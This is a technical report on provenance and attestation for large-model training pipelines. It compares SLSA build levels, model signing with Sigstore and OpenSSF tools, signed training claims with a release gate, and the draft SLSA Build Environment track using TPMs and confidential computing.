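The system would probably detect undeclared data that affects hundreds of updates. It would usually miss a swapped checkpoint, which needs only one false update, unless it always replayed the first update after a restart.

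Liu and Sharma tested their system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, including runs spread over several machines. It added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use of the largest model. At that rate, a 60-day run would take up to 11 days longer. Zero-knowledge proofs would be far slower. According to Liu and Sharma, one such method needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their largest.

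In this design, the component that signs the records runs beside the untrusted training program on the trainer's own machines, whereas SLSA Level 3 requires a platform to keep signing keys out of the tenant's reach. Obfuscated code hides the keys, but this protects them less well than a separate machine would. The practical version's security depends on the assumption that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter that code. However, the method provides evidence that the declared data produced the weights, which no SLSA level requires. It suits a small research group that wants others to believe its results and has no separate team to run a control plane.

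### Six training claims and a release gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper from March 2026, starts with an organization deciding whether to admit a model into its own systems. The paper proposes six kinds of claim about training. Each is an in-toto statement signed through Sigstore and tied to the model's digest, so nobody can attach it to a different file.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos do not specify whether the platform or the tenant issues these claims, and this is the decisive question for SLSA. The last column of the table lists what a control plane could establish without relying on the training job.

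| Claim | Contents | What a control plane could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset versions or digests, sampling rules | Which dataset it supplied, but not how the program sampled it |
| Code lineage | Scripts, configuration, commits | All of it, if the control plane fetches the code |
| Dependencies and environment | Lists of pinned packages, container image, library versions | The image, but not packages that the job installs later |
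| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, hashed seeds | The settings at the start, and later changes that pass through it |
| Computing context | Hashed accelerator type and software versions | The hardware, and the drivers if tenants cannot change them |
| Run metadata | Times, checksum of the log, digests of the outputs | The times; the log comes from the job |

If the training job automatically generates and signs all six claims, the result could meet Level 1. The signature would show which job or developer made the claims, but malicious code in the job could falsify their contents. The same list could support Level 2 if the control plane issued the claims it can establish and the job issued the rest in a separate statement. Level 3 would also require isolation, which the six claims don't cover.

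Hashing some of the values also makes them harder to verify. A verifier can check that a hashed driver version equals one expected version, but to check that it is newer than the last version with a known vulnerability, the verifier would have to hash every acceptable version and look for a match.

A second set of claims covers the model's release, including its file format, whether it includes its own code, and the results of malware scans. An automated gate checks both sets before a model enters a trusted environment, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing. If a trial load in a sandbox then reveals suspicious network connections, the gate blocks the checkpoint.

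A gate like this would do the verification that SLSA relies on but leaves to others. Its value is still untested, because *Attesting LLM Pipelines* describes a planned evaluation but reports no results. The plan covers a compromised package, malicious files from a model hub and models with backdoors. It would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. This could overstate the protection, since a policy can raise a warning without stopping the attack. The paper acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need separate tests of the model's behaviour.

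### What a signature on finished weights shows

Signing has spread further than provenance. On 4 April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of OpenSSF's model-signing software. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project. The software handles models of any size and format, and it accepts ordinary keys and self-signed certificates as well as Sigstore. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it to make another model.

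The signature covers only the digests of the model's files and records nothing about the training data, settings or machines. If an intruder swaps a checkpoint on day 30 of the 60-day run and nobody notices, the company signs the finished weights on day 60, and users who check the signature can confirm only that the files are the ones the company signed. A signature would be just as valid on a model trained on poisoned data or with a vulnerable framework, both of which *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists among the risks of openly available models.

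A valid signature on a model does not prove that the signer trained it. A company could download another developer's weights, sign them under its own name and release them, and the signature would pass verification. An earlier signature by the original developer might expose the copying, but only if someone compared the two.

CoSAI defines three maturity levels for model signing, which are separate from SLSA's levels. The first ties a model's files to their signer. The second links the signatures of related models, such as a fine-tuned model and its base. Only the third adds structured statements about how the producer made the model, which automated policies can check. The first level requires no provenance, so a model that meets it can still be at SLSA Build Level 0.

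The largest example of adoption in CoSAI's paper is Nvidia, which has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. Signing protects customers against tampering with the files in the catalogue or in transit, which SLSA classes as publication and distribution threats. It does not protect against threats to the build itself.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Sigstore suggests building signing into training frameworks, so that the ordinary command for saving a model also signs it. This removes the unsigned period after training, but it has the same weakness as a signing key in the checkpoint writer. A certificate that names the training job rather than a person at least shows which job's identity signed the weights.

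Slow hashing has been an obstacle to frequent checks. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that GPT2-XL, a model of about 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 more to hash on a CPU. They moved the hashing to the GPU, which made authentication up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. At that speed, a run could check each checkpoint as it loads. However, their system copies the private key into GPU memory for signing. This conflicts with Level 3 if a tenant's code controls that GPU, although the system could still verify signatures there without a secret key.

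OpenSSF describes a model hub that automatically verifies each signature and marks the model as "signed" for users to see, with access controls that determine who may sign for an organization. Users could easily assume that label means more than it does. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to watch Sigstore's log for signatures they did not make, because someone who stole a signer's identity could get the same label for a malicious model.

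### Published provenance for large models

A limited search of research papers found no developer that had published SLSA provenance for training a large model in 2025 or 2026. The search did not cover company websites or model hubs, where such provenance is more likely to appear, so some may exist. A developer may also generate provenance and keep it private, as SLSA permits within one organization.

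The state of the tools makes a public record unlikely, at least before late 2025. When the signing software reached version 1.0, Sigstore still described trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step. The published experiments also used models far smaller than the largest ones. If the 60-day run stores each weight in two bytes, its 500 gigabytes hold 250 billion parameters, more than 120 times as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested.

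## The draft track for attesting the build environment

Atlas and PAL*M use trusted hardware to provide evidence about the machines that trained a model. The build track does not require such evidence. Build Level 3 requires a fresh, isolated environment, but a verifier has to trust that the operator started each one clean. If an intruder adds malware to the image the platform uses to start builds, every new environment contains that malware from the start, and the provenance still looks normal.

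SLSA contributors are developing a Build Environment track to close this gap. Its levels, BuildEnv 1 to 3, are separate from the build levels. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, the goal is to make tampering with build machines detectable. The track was still a draft in late November 2026, when SLSA described its requirements as "subject to significant change".

The published draft of SLSA's *Build Environment track* had the same wording in February and early October 2026. A proposed revision from April sets out the checks more fully, but SLSA had not incorporated it by early October.

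### Measurements, quotes and trusted hardware

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of part of a system, such as a program, its configuration or the data it starts with. A reference value is the measurement that a good copy of that part would give. A quote is a set of measurements signed by a hardware component, or by software that imitates one. A verifier can ask for a quote that includes a random number it has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old quote as a new one.

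The usual component is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps measurements in registers. Programs can add a measurement to a register but cannot set the register to a value of their choice. If a register contains R and the next measurement is m, the new value is H(R ∥ m), where H is a hash function and ∥ joins the two numbers. Suppose a machine loads a bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), then a kernel, then the system files, with measurements m1, m2 and m3. Starting from 0, the register goes through these values:

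- R1 = H(0 ∥ m1)
- R2 = H(R1 ∥ m2)
- R3 = H(R2 ∥ m3)

If an intruder replaces the bootloader, m1 changes, and so do all three register values. The malicious bootloader cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran and only a restart clears the register.

A virtual machine normally has no physical TPM of its own, so the hypervisor gives it a virtual one. Quotes from a virtual TPM are only as reliable as the hypervisor, which could report the expected measurements while running something else.

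A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this dependence. It is a protected area of a processor that shields a program, or a whole virtual machine, from the other software on the same computer, including the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the protected memory and can sign quotes with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are then called confidential virtual machines.

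### What each level adds

The table follows the April revision. In it, the hypervisor represents what SLSA calls the host interface, the component that the build platform uses to request new environments. On some platforms, the host interface is a container manager.

| Level | Who attests | Who verifies | What the verifier no longer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildEnv 1 | The image producer, with signed provenance | The build platform, before setup | The registry and network that deliver the image |
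| BuildEnv 2 | The hypervisor, with a quote, and the build agent, with a link between the quote and the build | The hypervisor at boot; the control plane at admission and dispatch | The platform's stored copy of the image, and administrators' remote access to the environment |
| BuildEnv 3 | Trusted hardware, together with the build agent | The control plane | The hypervisor, the rest of the host's software and its administrators |

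At BuildEnv 1, the image needs provenance at Build Level 2 or higher, and the platform must meet Build Level 2. The image producer can be the platform's operator or an outside company. A producer that keeps its image private can distribute an attestation of the image's digest instead.

An image can change between the check on arrival and a later boot. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of an intruder who alters the platform's stored copy after it passes the check. Rehashing a large image before every boot may be impractical, so SLSA suggests mechanisms such as dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block when a program reads it.

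BuildEnv 2 therefore adds checks at boot, when the control plane admits the environment to a pool of waiting machines, and when it dispatches a build to it. Both the process that produces the image and the platform must meet Build Level 3. A training cluster that reuses an environment across builds fails Build Level 3, so it cannot reach BuildEnv 2, regardless of its hardware.

Cloud companies often install maintenance programs in virtual machines so that administrators can log in, add users or reset passwords. Someone with stolen administrator credentials could use these programs to alter a running build. The image producer has to disable them, and the quote then shows that the machine booted from an image without them.

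BuildEnv 2 only partly addresses the malicious administrators whom Build Level 3 excludes. The published draft's overview lists tampering through the control plane as the level's main target, but a later note says that verifiers still trust the control plane at BuildEnv 2 and 3 because it checks the quotes. An administrator who can change the control plane could make it accept a bad quote or skip the check. The April revision is more consistent because it puts reducing trust in the control plane out of scope.

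BuildEnv 3 is meant to protect the build environment from intruders in the software underneath it. This is most useful to a company that rents its machines, because the cloud provider's administrators can otherwise access the memory of every virtual machine. According to the published draft, some cloud providers put a layer of their own software, called a paravisor, inside the protected area, and the verifier still has to trust that layer.

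### One build from image to dispatch

Suppose the developer of the small library uses a platform that meets BuildEnv 3 under the April revision. The digests and the build number are invented.

1. An image producer builds an image and signs its provenance. It also signs reference values for the bootloader (3c90), the kernel (8d41), the build agent (2b7e) and the root file system (c95a), which contains the system's programs and settings.
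2. The build platform downloads the image and verifies its provenance.
3. The hypervisor boots a virtual machine from the image, compares the components with their reference values and records the measurements.
4. The build agent, the platform's own program for running builds inside the virtual machine, obtains a quote from the trusted hardware. This quote also covers the initial state of the hypervisor.
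5. The control plane checks the agent and the quote. If they match the reference values, it admits the virtual machine to the pool and signs a record of the result.
6. The developer publishes a new release, and the control plane assigns build 7712 to this virtual machine. The agent signs an attestation that ties the quote to build 7712 and to the hardware. The control plane verifies the attestation and signs a second result.
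7. The agent runs the developer's steps. When they finish, the platform includes the signed results in the library's Build Level 3 provenance.

If an intruder had replaced the kernel, the quote would contain a value such as e6f2 instead of the 8d41 the control plane expected, and the virtual machine would never enter the pool. The link in step 6 prevents a dishonest operator from running the build on an infected machine while presenting a quote from a clean one.

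However, step 6 does not require anyone to measure the machine again. The attestation refers to the quote from boot, so the boot measurements still match if someone alters a program in memory while the machine waits in the pool. SLSA also leaves the response to a failed check up to each platform.

### What changed in the April revision

| Subject | Published draft, February to October | April revision |
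|---|---|---|
| Result of the image check at BuildEnv 1 | The platform must sign and distribute it | The platform may do so |
| Components with reference values at BuildEnv 2 | Bootloader, kernel, build agent and root file system | Each platform's design determines them |
| Control plane's checks at BuildEnv 2 | Before dispatch | Before admission and again before dispatch |
| Hardware at BuildEnv 3 | A TPM, confidential computing or an equivalent recommended | A TPM or equivalent allowed, a TEE strongly recommended |
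| Check results in the build's provenance | No requirement | Required at BuildEnv 3 |
| Distributed builds | A heading followed by "TODO" | The heading is gone |

Putting the results in the provenance would help verifiers by keeping the evidence about an artifact and its environment in one place. Letting each platform choose which components to measure is more questionable, because two platforms could both reach BuildEnv 2 after measuring different ones. The April text still lacked the examples that might have set a common standard.

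The revision also drops the published draft's inaccurate claim that BuildEnv 3 provides evidence of "continuous integrity" for the environment's whole lifetime. That draft's requirements call only for measurements of the initial state. A confidential virtual machine keeps the host's software out of its memory for as long as it runs, but this protection does not provide continuous evidence of integrity. An ordinary TPM provides neither the protection nor the evidence after boot. According to the published draft, BuildEnv 3 requires a confidential virtual machine in practice, but the formal requirement in both versions would accept a TPM. A verifier should therefore find out which technology a BuildEnv 3 platform uses.

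### Old evidence in a long run

For a five-minute build, a quote taken at boot describes a recent state, unless the machine has waited a long time in the pool. If the 60-day run is one build, machines that never fail can keep the same environment throughout, so on day 60 their quotes may still date from day 1. Those quotes would not reflect malware that entered through the training program on day 2.

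Rebuilding the environment every five days, as suggested earlier, would keep every quote less than about five days old. If each of the 41 segments starts on freshly booted machines, the control plane has to check 10,250 quotes, one per machine at each start, which software can do automatically.

Some spare machines run other jobs before joining a training run, as at Reflection AI. The platform has to reboot such a machine from the approved image and obtain a new quote before it joins, because a quote taken before the other job would not show any changes that job made.

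Even a recent quote covers only part of the software that matters. Both versions of the draft assume that software in the approved image is trustworthy, so a backdoored training framework already in that image gives the expected measurement. They also assume that software a build installs later is trustworthy. Boot measurements don't cover that software, so a training script that arrives after dispatch, or a library in a shared directory, would leave the quote unchanged.

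SLSA contributors may add a fourth level with hardware-attested checks of the environment's integrity during a build, but they have published no requirements for it. On a training machine, such checks could compare the program's code with reference values every few minutes and catch an intruder who changes that code in memory. They could not check the weights this way, because the weights change at every training step and nobody knows the correct values in advance.

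### Physical machines and distributed jobs

The track requires a hosted build platform from BuildEnv 1 upward. As in the build track, a company's own cluster may qualify. Bare-metal machines, which are physical machines that run jobs without a hypervisor, pose a greater difficulty because SLSA says only that a future version may cover them.

Operators often run training containers directly on physical machines for full hardware speed. The draft accepts a container image as a build image but doesn't yet cover bare metal, so it is unclear whether it covers this arrangement. A container has no boot process of its own, since it starts as an ordinary process on the host. According to the draft, the container manager may need modifications before it can produce quotes and check measurements. The technique would work on physical machines, whose TPMs can measure the firmware, bootloader and kernel.

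Neither version covers builds that run on many machines. They don't specify whether all 250 machines in the 60-day run need valid quotes, or whether a replacement needs one before it joins. The only safe rule is to check every machine, since a corrupted gradient from one can spread to all the others. The control plane could enforce this by giving network and storage credentials only to machines it has admitted. SPIRE could be a starting point, since it can check a machine's security chip before issuing an identity.

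### Accelerators and the cost of protecting them

The four components listed in the published draft do not include accelerator firmware. An operator may measure additional components but does not have to, so a training machine could reach BuildEnv 3 even if nobody had checked its GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic.

Attestation for a single accelerator already exists. Nvidia's H100 can sign measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a confidential virtual machine can check them before sending the GPU any data. PAL*M relies on this feature and reports overhead of less than 11%.

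If the 11% figure applied to the 60-day run, training would take up to 6.6 days longer and use up to 316,800 more accelerator-hours. At the $2 per hour assumed earlier, that would cost up to about $634,000. A large run might slow down more, because much of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out of protected memory. With an H100, data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU through a buffer outside that memory. The extra copying and encryption take time, while calculations inside the GPU run at close to normal speed.

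Exchanging gradients between machines adds further overhead, because a TEE normally blocks the direct writes into another machine's memory that fast clusters use. The machines have to copy and encrypt the data before sending it, or use newer hardware that gives an attested device direct access to protected memory. Nvidia designed the H100's successor, Blackwell, to also encrypt the direct links between GPUs, but those links don't replace the network that connects a whole cluster. A limited search found no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of confidential training on hundreds of machines, so the overhead for a run of this size is unknown.

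The control plane would also have more quotes to check, with one for each of the 250 machines and 2,000 accelerators, or 2,250 at every start. If one quote in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason, such as a firmware update missing from the reference values, the chance of at least one failure at a given start would be about 20%. An operator would need spare machines ready and a firm rule against letting an unverified machine join just because the others are waiting.

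Both versions of the draft put physical attacks out of scope, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing or patterns of memory use. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to observe memory traffic and extract secret keys from processors with these protections. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a false quote for a machine that has no protection. A company that trains in its own data centre therefore still has to control who can open the servers and record who did so during the 60 days.
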